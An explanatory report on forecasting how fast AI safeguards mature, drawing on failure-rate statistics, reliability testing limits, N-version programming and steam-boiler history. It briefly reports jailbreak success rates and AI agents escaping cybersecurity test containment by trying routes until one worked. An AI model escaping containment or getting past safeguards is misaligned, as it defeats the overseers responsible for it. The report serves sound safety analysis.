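# How fast safety engineering matures: base rates from past technologies and what they imply for AI safeguards

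## What a base rate for safety engineering is

Safety engineering is the work of keeping technical systems, such as aircraft, nuclear reactors and software, from doing harm. For some of these, records exist of how often they failed over time. A base rate is how often, or how fast, something has happened in similar past cases, used as a starting point for a forecast. The useful base rate for safety engineering is how quickly serious failures became rarer in earlier technologies. People who have to judge the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) want this rate because AI safeguards are too new for their own record to establish how fast they will improve.

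### Forecasting from the case and from its kind

Most people start a forecast from the details of the case at hand. *Beware the 'inside view'*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, describes an example from one of his own projects. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, the team had an outline and a couple of chapters, and he asked each member to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The guesses clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the group's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox answered that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could not think of a team that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. The book took eight years to finish.

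Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky later called the team's method the inside view. The team had extrapolated from its plan and early progress without allowing for unforeseeable problems such as illnesses, divorces and quarrels with bureaucracies. The outside view starts from the base rate in a reference class, which is a set of past cases, and adjusts from there. Fox ranked the team a little below average, so the adjusted forecast was a little worse than seven to ten years with a 40 percent chance of failure. Fox already knew these facts when he guessed about two years, like everyone else.

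Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figure a fluke. He claims only that the outside view, with a well-chosen reference class, shows roughly where the answer lies. Choosing the class is hard when the subject is as unusual as AI. Fox's "seven to ten years" also describes only the teams that finished. A list of technologies that became safe is incomplete in the same way, because it omits those that stalled or that their makers abandoned. A base rate for safety engineering therefore has to include the share of technologies that became safe as well as the time they took.

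### Failures, defects and exposure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. A system that follows its specification exactly can still fail in this sense if the specification described the job badly. The paper calls the underlying cause a fault. A plainer word is defect, meaning a mistake in a system that can cause a failure. A defect that an attacker can exploit is a vulnerability.

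Defects and failures are easy to confuse, but their numbers can change independently. Suppose a program that screens requests to a chatbot works in English and French but lets Welsh through unchecked. The defect exists from the first day but has no effect until somebody types a dangerous request in Welsh, which the program wrongly marks as harmless. A failure occurs only if the chatbot then answers the request instead of refusing it. Engineers could repair a hundred such dormant defects without changing the number of failures that users see, and then halve that number by repairing one defect that is triggered every day.

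To know whether failures are becoming rarer, a forecaster also needs to know the exposure, which is the amount of use over which the failures were counted. Exposure can be measured in flight hours, miles, requests or agent tasks (an agent is an AI system that takes actions with software tools). The failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure. Suppose an agent causes 20 serious failures over a million tasks in one year and 40 over ten million tasks the next. The number of failures has doubled, but the rate has fallen fivefold, from 20 per million tasks to 4 per million. The increase in failures matters to the people harmed and to anyone who pays compensation, while the lower rate is better evidence about the engineering.

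For example, California collects reports of disengagements, in which a self-driving test car leaves autonomous mode (these are not crashes). Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed the reports of four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo had the most disengagements, 224 to Zoox's 58, but it had driven much further. Zoox's rate was about seven times Waymo's, at 0.593 per thousand miles compared with 0.083. Pan, Hong and Xie write that "without exposure, N(t) is not a rate", where N(t) is the running count of failures and exposure here is miles driven.

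### The time to a tenfold fall

Technologies differ in what they count. Crashes per flight and failures per request have no common scale, but the speed at which each of them falls does. The common unit here is the time to a tenfold fall: the years a failure rate takes to drop to a tenth of its starting value. If the rate declines by the same percentage every year, two measurements are enough to work it out:

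T = t × ln 10 / ln(old rate / new rate)

T is the time to a tenfold fall, t is the time between the two measurements, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula assumes steady decline, which means that the logarithm of the rate drops by the same amount each year, ln(old rate / new rate) / t. A tenfold fall lowers the logarithm by ln 10, or about 2.303. If the fall from 20 to 4 failures per million tasks took four years, the ratio of the rates is 5, ln 5 is about 1.609, and T is 4 × 2.303 / 1.609, or about 5.7 years. If it took one year, T is about 1.4 years.

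The formula works only when the failure rate has fallen. If the two rates are equal it has no answer, and if the new rate is higher it gives a negative number. Real failure rates also don't fall steadily. Repairs may come fast at first and slow down later, and reliability growth models exist to account for this. T also doesn't show whether a system is safe. A tenfold fall from one failure in a hundred uses leaves one in a thousand, which would be far too many for an airliner but perhaps tolerable for a spelling checker.

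### What AI safeguards are, and who defeats them

An AI safeguard is any measure people take to stop an AI system from causing harm. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) sorts the technical ones by when they act. During training, developers can remove dangerous material from the text a model learns from and have people rate its answers so that it learns to refuse harmful requests. Once the model is part of a product, separate programs can screen its inputs and outputs. After release, developers watch how people use the system. Safeguards also include limits on access, such as a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps an agent from posting to the internet or changing files elsewhere on a computer.

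Developers stack these measures so that one can catch what another misses. If a filter misses one dangerous request in ten and the model behind it wrongly answers one in ten, the pair should let through one in a hundred, provided their failures are independent. A disguise that fools both brings the figure back towards one in ten. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying failure rates in this way for groups of AI agents, which tend to fail together when they run on the same model.

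Some failures are accidents, as when Air Canada's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. Attackers cause others deliberately, for instance by disguising a request for help with a weapon. The distinction affects what a failure rate means, because attackers look for a new defect when a developer repairs one, while ordinary users don't change their questions in response. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that monitoring and control can prevent many kinds of unintentional harm but are weaker against attacks tuned to defeat them.

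Exposure is also harder to define for attacks, because failures can be counted per attacker, per attempt or per request. In figures that AI developers reported for models released up to the summer of 2025, attackers with ten attempts got past the safeguards about half the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7 percent. Attackers learn between attempts, so the 7 percent is only a rough guide, but it shows how much a rate per attempt can differ from a rate per attacker. The rate per request is lower still, because most requests are innocent. It also depends on the share of requests that are hostile. If that share rises from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand, failures per request rise tenfold even though the safeguards haven't changed.

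A few cases fall between accidents and attacks. In several cybersecurity tests that Pan and colleagues cite, AI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and affected real systems. These were accidents in origin, since no outsider caused them. But to the people who built the containment, they looked more like attacks, because the agents kept trying routes until one worked. It seems unwise to expect such failures to decline at the same rate as ordinary accidents.

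### What changes between two years and twenty

Developers need the estimate when they decide whether to release a model. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If the failure rate falls tenfold in two years, delaying such a release by six months would cut the rate by 44 percent. If the same fall takes twenty years, the delay would cut the rate by only 6 percent, and the company would do better to restrict who can use the model or what it can do. Both figures assume that engineers learn as much during the delay as they would after release, which is doubtful for defects that only real use uncovers.

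Regulators face the question when they set deadlines. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society open to serious harm. A law that gave developers three years to achieve a tenfold fall would be easy to meet if such a fall takes two years. If it takes twenty, the rate would drop by only 29 percent before the deadline, and the law would amount to a ban or, more likely, go unenforced.

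Forecasters of AI risk care about the total number of failures that occur while the failure rate is falling. If use stays constant and the rate declines steadily, future failures will total T / ln 10 years' worth at today's rate. Constant use is an optimistic assumption, so the table also shows how the yearly number of failures changes if use doubles every year.

| Time to a tenfold fall | Fall in the failure rate per year | Failures still to come at constant use, in years' worth at today's rate | Yearly change in the number of failures if use doubles every year |
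|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 68% | 0.9 | −37% |
| 5 years | 37% | 2.2 | +26% |
| 10 years | 21% | 4.3 | +59% |
| 20 years | 11% | 8.7 | +78% |

When use doubles every year, the failure rate per use must fall tenfold about every 3.3 years to keep the number of failures per year constant. If it falls more slowly, failures increase each year even though each use is getting safer.

Slow progress in safety engineering matters less if people wait to use AI until it is safe. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people largely do wait in high-stakes work. They say safety already limits how fast AI spreads there, partly through regulation and partly because people discover faults when they use it. A tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate when its maker tested it, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was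 whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand road testing only as far as safety allowed. If all high-stakes uses follow this pattern, a twenty-year timeline for safety engineering mostly means a long wait for the benefits.

General-purpose AI fits the argument less well. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that occasional use is a poor measure of adoption, and they may be right about the economy, but an attacker needs only access. Exposure to misuse can therefore grow much faster than safeguards improve. If safeguards take twenty years to mature, they would be weak for many years on systems that anyone can use.

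The main question is when serious safeguard failures per unit of use will fall to a tenth of their end-2026 level. That would happen by the end of 2028 if a tenfold fall takes two years, and by the end of 2046 if it takes twenty. Nobody can yet give the starting level with confidence. For AI agents, Pan and colleagues found no long-running field record that measures failures against exposure. Using a ratio reduces this problem because the share of failures that go unreported cancels out if it stays constant, but a change in that share distorts the result. If companies disclose one serious failure in five at the end of 2026 and two in five some years later, a true tenfold fall will look like a fivefold one.

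## Deciding what counts as mature, and what evidence would show it

Anyone who forecasts when AI safeguards will mature must first define "mature." "Safe" could mean that an agent never deletes a customer's database or that a chatbot never helps anyone make a nerve agent, and engineers might solve one of these problems decades before the other. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) notes that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a claim of dependability is useful only if it is explicit.

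### Stating the failure, the conditions and the evidence

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it states what counts as failure, the operating conditions and the evidence. If a developer reports one failure per million requests, readers still need to know whether a failure is a rude answer or a working recipe for a toxin, whether the requests came from customers or from a red team (testers who attack a system on purpose), and how anyone checked the answers.

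The definition should cover conduct as well as results. Pan and colleagues hold that an agent has failed if it delivers the right file by using a password it had no permission to use, even if the customer is happy. Researchers can also reasonably choose to count different failures for the same machine. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes one study of self-driving cars that counted disengagements and another that counted errors in the software that perceives the road. A forecast that combined the rate of improvement from one study with the starting level from the other would be meaningless.

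The severity of the failures counted matters as much as their kind. American drivers in 2013 had 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so counting deaths instead of reported crashes lowers the rate by a factor of about 170. Pan and colleagues expect AI agents to have many harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. If a forecaster pools them, the trend will mostly reflect repairs to the harmless failures and give almost no information about the catastrophic ones.

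The unit of exposure should depend on how the system can cause harm. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, recommend a failure rate over time for a system that continuously controls something dangerous. They prefer the probability of failure on demand for a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong. They would count failures of flight-control software per flight, because the danger is greatest at take-off and landing. A chatbot filter resembles the reactor's shutdown system, since it matters only when somebody makes a dangerous request. Failures per dangerous request is therefore the natural measure for the filter, while failures per task suits an agent that works unattended on a company's computers.

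### A low rate, a falling rate and a demonstrated rate

People call a technology mature when it rarely fails, when it has been getting steadily safer, or when somebody has shown that it meets a target. A technology often meets some of these criteria but not all of them, and the Californian disengagement reports give an example. The ranges below follow from the standard errors that Pan and colleagues report.

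| Company | Disengagements per thousand miles | Estimated change in the rate per month | 95% range for that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo had the lowest disengagement rate but no clear improvement. Pony AI improved fastest but still disengaged almost three times as often as Waymo. Under a simple model of random events, Waymo's rate also seemed to be falling slightly. But its monthly counts had about twice the variance the model predicts, and once Pan and colleagues widened the margin of error to match, they could not distinguish the decline from no change. In that situation, they advise continuing to monitor rather than reporting progress.

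None of the four companies had demonstrated safety in this way, because disengagements are only an indirect measure of danger. A car can behave hazardously without anyone taking over, and the log will omit the event.

In the rest of this report, a safeguard is mature when it has reached a stated failure rate and the evidence is strong enough to show it. This is the most demanding of the three meanings, and the one a regulator or insurer needs, since neither can act on a low rate that nobody can verify. A forecaster should therefore expect two dates, one when the failure rate reaches the target and a later one when people can know that it has.

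### How much failure-free use a demonstration takes

The gap between those dates depends on how much use it takes to show that a rate is low. The most favourable case is a test in which nothing goes wrong. Suppose failures occur at random at a constant rate r per unit of exposure. The probability of seeing none in n units is then

P(no failures) = e^(−rn)

A long clean record is unlikely if r is high. By convention, statisticians reject a rate that would have produced so clean a record less than 5 percent of the time. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

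n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

To show at this level of confidence that an agent causes at most one serious failure per million tasks, its developer needs about three million consecutive tasks without a serious failure. Showing each further tenfold improvement takes ten times as many such tasks. At a million tasks a month, it takes three months to show a rate of one in a million and 250 years to show a rate of one in a billion.

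*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND, applied this bound to self-driving cars. To show that their death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. If one person died during the test, the same level of confidence would require about 435 million miles.

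Showing that the cars are no worse than human drivers requires the least evidence. Kalra and Paddock also calculated what it would take to measure the rate with some precision, or to show that the cars are 20 percent safer than people. The times in brackets are for the same hundred cars.

| Kind of failure | To show a rate no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | To measure the rate to within 20% | To show a rate 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance that the test detects it |
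|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015 without a death. By the formula above, that record ruled out only death rates higher than about 230 per 100 million miles, roughly 210 times the human rate. The human benchmark was also falling, from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, mostly because car makers improved their designs.

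The calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes during the test. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a mailing-list discussion in which Lorenzo Strigini names this assumption but still thinks the conclusion is right for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving. The assumption is a serious problem for AI because developers often change their models and filters, and attackers change their methods in response. A clean record is therefore mostly evidence about how an old version of the system handled old attacks.

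### Why testing cannot establish the lowest rates

Aviation set a far harder target than road traffic. Civil airliners are usually required to have a catastrophic failure condition less than once per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

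In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long a test of such software would last. They took a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which gives an average time to failure of ten billion hours. A tester with one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure, and one with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. A good estimate would require more than one failure.

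They then considered whether engineers could save time by repairing each defect as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from six small experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs. But each remaining defect takes longer to appear than the last, and at ten inputs per second the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the wait for the last defect would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

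Littlewood and Strigini describe the same diminishing returns in the testing of a military command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They attribute this to a shortage of information, which a better statistical model cannot fix.

Their best-known result concerns what a clean record says about the future. They use Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. If two numbers, a and b, describe the starting belief, and the system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for at least another t hours is

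P = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

An observer who knows nothing else about the system can be represented by a = 1 and b = 0, which gives every possible failure rate equal weight. The formula then reduces to

P = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The probability is one half when t equals t₀. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 percent, the chance of another 100 is 91 percent, and the chance of another million is 0.1 percent. The observer would need 19 years without failure to be 95 percent sure of one more. These figures also assume that the system and its use stay the same. If use grows, the same rule applies to exposure instead of time. An agent that has completed ten million tasks safely has an even chance of completing the next ten million safely, but with growing use those may take only a few months.

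An observer who starts with a stronger belief in a system's reliability can reach a stronger conclusion from the same test. But in an example from Littlewood and Strigini, the required median time to failure is a million hours and the tester can run the system for only a thousand. The tester then has to believe before the test that the system meets the requirement, and the test adds almost nothing to that belief.

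These results rule out testing only for extreme targets. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for a system that receives inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If it gets one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to even the aviation target would take only about 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Under British guidelines for nuclear power, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to add separate safety mechanisms. By the zero-failure formula, supporting a claim at that limit takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is a manageable test.

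### What proof, past success and redundancy add

These calculations use only a system's failure record, but engineers have never relied on testing alone. They may also have proved parts of the system correct, used a method that worked before, or built in spare components. Littlewood and Strigini accept all of this as evidence and ask how much confidence it justifies.

A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification. The proof may contain a mistake, though Littlewood and Strigini expect better techniques to reduce that risk. Their deeper objection is that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may leave out something important. This problem seems worse for AI safeguards, because nobody has a formal specification of "does not help anyone build a weapon", and a proof about some simpler property would not address most of the risk.

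Past success with the same method is also limited evidence that the next system will be safe. If a method has produced a sufficiently safe system n times out of n, and the observer had no prior opinion of the method, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After five successes, this is 6/7, so the chance of failure is still about 14 percent. The formula holds only if the new system is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity for software.

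Redundancy can in principle give much higher reliability, because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. In an example from Butler and Finelli, three teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority answer. Each version fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is about one system failure in a hundred million hours, and engineers could still test each program individually. Without independence, the chance of system failure in a given hour could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

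John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students working separately at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, a task that came from an aerospace company. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already passed several million.

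Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9 percent of the time. But they failed together far more often than independent programs would, with as many as eight failing on the same input. At the average failure rate of 0.0007 per test, independent programs would have had less than a one in a trillion chance of eight failing together even once in a million tests. At the 99 percent confidence level, Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, and other researchers later confirmed the result.

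Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating it. The likely cause of the shared failures is that some inputs are harder than others, and programmers working separately tend to make mistakes on the same ones. This applies to professionals too, although it is fair to object that most of the programmers in the experiment were students with only a few months of work experience. According to Littlewood and Strigini, experiments found that several versions were more reliable than one, but by much less than if the versions failed independently. The gain therefore has to be measured, and for very low failure rates, measuring it takes as long as testing the whole system.

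The idea has returned now that language models have made programs easy to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun to generate many versions from one specification. If a single model writes all of them, there is even less reason to expect independent mistakes than there was with 27 students. Developers of layered AI safeguards should likewise measure how often the layers fail together before multiplying their failure rates.

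### What AI developers offer as evidence

AI developers mostly offer results of tests before release, such as how often a red team defeated the safeguards, and accounts of incidents. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, all published reports on agents that had gone beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests. Such reports help engineers understand causes, but Pan and colleagues would not use them to estimate a failure rate because they include no figures for exposure. Many research studies inject faults into simulated tasks and record how agents cope, but nobody has yet checked whether those faults matter in real use.

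A safety case would bring such evidence together in a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before training of the most capable models continues. Pan and colleagues recommend that engineers write a similar document, the reliability case, before giving a system more autonomy. They filled one in for the Californian road tests. The right-hand column below sketches what a filter against requests for help with weapons would need under the same headings.

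| Element | Self-driving tests in California | A chatbot's weapons filter (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended function | Driving on public roads under the state's testing rules | Blocking requests for help with weapons |
| Operating conditions | Public roads in California, December 2017 to November 2019 | Named model and filter versions, languages and kinds of attacker |
| Failure | Car leaves autonomous mode | Chatbot gives help above a stated level of danger |
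| Measure | Disengagements per mile | Failures per dangerous request |
| Evidence | Reports that the state requires from companies | Red-team tests, plus checks on a sample of real conversations |
| Limits | Disengagements are not crashes | Undetected failures, new methods of attack |

For the filter, finding failures is harder than getting enough exposure. A service with 70 million weekly users, each sending one request a week, would handle 300 million requests in about a month. If one in ten thousand were dangerous, that would be 30,000 dangerous requests, enough to support a claim at the old British nuclear limit if none succeeded. But failures are harder to notice than fatal car crashes, because a chatbot that helps a poisoner leaves only a conversation that looks like millions of others. If the developer's monitoring catches half of all failures, the required exposure doubles to 6 /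 r. If the developer doesn't know what share it catches, a clean record can't support any bound on the failure rate.

Evidence about AI systems also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues want developers to retest the affected parts whenever they change a model, prompt, tool or policy, since results for the old configuration may no longer hold. A developer that replaces its model every six months has at most six months to build up a record of failure-free operation for each version, unless it can show that the new version behaves like the old one in the ways that matter for safety.

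A safety case for further training has even less evidence to draw on, because the model doesn't exist yet. Developers would have to argue from earlier models, tests of the containment around the training run, and the design of the safeguards. Earlier models are a weak guide if the new one is more capable, because safeguards that worked on them may not work on it. Containment is easier to test in advance. Engineers can repeatedly attack a sandbox with existing agents, although failed attacks would show only that the sandbox resists the attacks those agents can find.

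## Choosing which past technologies to compare with

A forecaster who uses older technologies to estimate how fast AI safeguards will improve first has to choose which technologies to use. Someone who thinks of AI as a new kind of software will use a different rate of improvement than someone who thinks of it as a new kind of reactor, and both can defend their choice.

### One safeguard, several reference classes

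An insurer estimating how likely a driver is to crash can look at all drivers in the same city, or only at those of the same age or with the same type of car. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that this choice might change the estimate by 20 percent, a small enough difference for insurance. The choice matters much more for rarer events. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on the possibility, in 2015, that Greece would leave the euro. No country had left the euro before, but a Greek exit would also have been a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced currency conversion, each of which has its own set of past cases.

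The reference class problem is that one case belongs to many classes, and each class gives a different base rate. A filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, for example, is a computer program, a target for attackers, a safety device and a product of machine learning. If failures fell tenfold in five years in one of these classes but took thirty years to do so in another, a forecaster would need a reason to prefer either figure.

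Estimates can vary enormously. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected reference classes for the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070. His starting estimate ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a roughly 1,700-fold difference, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes. Within consumer products alone, his figures for the share with a serious defect ranged from about one in five billion to 58.5 percent, depending on the product and on what counted as serious.

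Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep proposing a class that suits its argument. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others. The exercise also shows which class someone must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In his analysis, people who give more weight to what humans did to other animals should worry more about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and conclude that extinction from AI has no usable reference class. Their objection is weaker against forecasts of safeguard failures, which have closer precedents. Tricking a chatbot into ignoring its rules, for example, is much more like breaking into a website than human extinction is like any past event. But their test for a good reference class still applies: a forecast is accurate to the extent that the process behind the future event resembles the process behind the past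 ones.

### Four classes and six features

How quickly a technology becomes safer depends on how its failures are repaired. Failures become rarer when someone notices one, works out its cause and fixes it, and the fix reaches the systems in use and keeps working. Each feature in the table below makes at least one of these steps easier or harder, or changes how many failures occur in the meantime. The entries are rough judgments, and every class has exceptions.

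| Feature | Ordinary software defects | Software under attack | Physical industries with accident investigation | Earlier machine learning | AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent attacker | No | Yes | Rarely | Yes for spam filters, rarely for cars or medical tools | Yes for misuse, and perhaps the AI system itself |
| How often makers replace the system | Frequent updates, but much old code stays | Frequent updates, but much old code stays | Every few decades | Every few months or years | Every few months |
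| Whether engineers understand its workings | Mostly | Mostly | Poorly at first, well later | Well for simple models, poorly for complex ones | Poorly |
| Whether failures are visible and survivable | Usually both | Often hidden, usually survivable | Visible, and survivable for society | Visible in cars, often hidden elsewhere | Often hidden, with dispute over whether society could survive the worst |
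| How fast use grows | Fast | Fast | Slowly | Slowly in high-stakes work, fast online | Very fast |
| Whether law compels repair | Rarely | In some industries | Usually, after the early decades | For cars and medical devices | Only in part, and only recently |

Ordinary software is the natural comparison for AI accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong file. It has a long record, and a fixed defect usually stays fixed. Software under attack is a closer comparison for deliberate misuse, because attackers adapt to fixes. Security researchers use vulnerability disclosure, in which outsiders report a weakness to the developer so that it can be fixed before attackers exploit it. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, a project with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explores how far this procedure could work for AI safeguards.

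However, some misuse of AI involves no vulnerability that an engineer could find and fix. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe an attacker who asks a chatbot for a persuasive email to steal an employee's password. A marketing department could make the same request, and the model can't tell the two apart because the harmful plan exists only in the attacker's software. They consider this weakness inherent in training models to refuse misuse, and would put the main defences in email scanners and web browsers instead. If they are right, refusals may never become ten times more reliable against this kind of attack, however quickly engineers repair vulnerabilities in other software. Progress would appear as fewer successful thefts, which a developer's own tests don't measure.

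Earlier machine learning shares more of AI's unusual technical features, but there is little record of its use in dangerous work. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, in areas such as crime, insurance and child protection. Most used simple methods that were decades old, and none used modern methods like those behind chatbots. Social media recommendation algorithms have been used much more, but researchers still disagree about what harm they cause, so nobody can say how fast that harm has declined.

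Physical industries resemble AI least, but forecasters may still rely on them because they keep the best accident statistics. Those statistics also measure more than the performance of one safeguard. The Roots of Progress' *No silver bullet* traces how great city fires became rare. Cities acquired steam pumps, hydrants, telegraph alarms, sprinklers, professional fire departments and buildings of brick and concrete. Electric light removed many open flames, although shoddy wiring at first made fires more common. The decline in city fires reflects all of these measures, so it is a poor comparison for the failure rate of a single chatbot filter.

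These differences suggest choosing a separate reference class for each kind of failure instead of one for AI as a whole. An agent's accidental deletions and a terrorist's attempts to get past a filter can reasonably have different base rates, even if both involve the same model.

### Steam boilers

*High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (Leveson, 1992) works through one comparison in detail. Engineers still found it useful in 2021, when IEEE PSES, a professional society, reprinted it in its *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*.

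James Watt's steam engines ran at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. He opposed higher pressures because he thought the danger of explosion unacceptable. After his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England soon built more powerful high-pressure engines. A boiler exploded at Greenwich in 1803. The historian Richard Hills writes that the boy who knew how to work the engine had gone off to catch eels, and a labourer stopped it without releasing the safety valve. The blog post *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005) reproduces Hills's account and likens software to steam boilers before safety equipment, but the Greenwich boiler had a safety valve and lacked a trained operator.

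Engineers later added lead plugs that were supposed to melt when a boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. Leveson explains that engineers understood the engine far better than the boiler, where corrosion and pressure build-up caused the trouble, and did not understand how boilers generate steam until well after 1850. They had also designed the safety devices for careful owners and operators, but many operators had little training and could get more work done by overriding the devices. After an explosion, people usually blamed the operator or the owner and seldom the designer.

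Governments were slow to act. In 1817 a committee of the British Parliament recommended frequent boiler inspections, without result. In the United States, the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia spent six years studying explosions, with the help of the federal government's first research grant for technology. It disproved popular theories about steam, published guidelines for building safer boilers and urged Congress to regulate them. Laws that made companies compensate the families of dead passengers did not reduce explosions. In 1852 Congress passed a law that reduced explosions on steamboats, but locomotive and factory boilers continued to explode.

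Britain enforced high standards late in the nineteenth century, and in 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people there, compared with 383 in the United States. The United States had about twice as many people, but its deaths per head were still more than ten times as high. It may also have had more boilers per head, which would explain part of the remaining gap. Engineers in both countries could draw on the same science, which suggests that enforcement explains much of the difference. A forecaster who takes a base rate from steam boilers therefore needs to specify the country and the laws in force.

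Leveson saw the same pattern in the software of her own time. Computer hardware had improved much faster than methods for writing dependable programs, as engines had improved faster than boilers. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, removed the usual hardware safety devices because they trusted software to replace them. They put hardware safety devices back only after seven accidents involving massive overdoses. Leveson recommended keeping critical programs simple. A Canadian nuclear plant had a shutdown program of about 6,000 lines, short enough for engineers to check mathematically. A British plant was seeking approval for a 100,000-line shutdown program that also helped control the reactor.

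Like the early boiler makers, AI developers can build systems whose failures they can't fully explain. Their customers may also gain by overriding safeguards, for example by giving an agent more access than it needs so that it finishes sooner. In other ways boilers were the easier problem, because nobody was trying to make them explode, steam behaved the same way in each new model, and explosions were hard to miss. Even so, Congress didn't pass an effective law until 1852, 36 years after the earliest explosions in the government's count. Effective AI regulation could take less time, because governments in the early nineteenth century were unusually reluctant to interfere with private business. But boiler science and the law both had to catch up, and a forecast based only on how fast engineers repair defects would leave out the legal delay.

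### What the records leave out

The history of boilers also shows why early failure rates are hard to work out. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboats exploded between 1816 and 1848, killing 2,562 people. The estimate doesn't include the number of voyages, so we can't calculate a failure rate from it. Good statistics usually come from inspectors, insurers and professional bodies, and an industry tends to get these only after many accidents.

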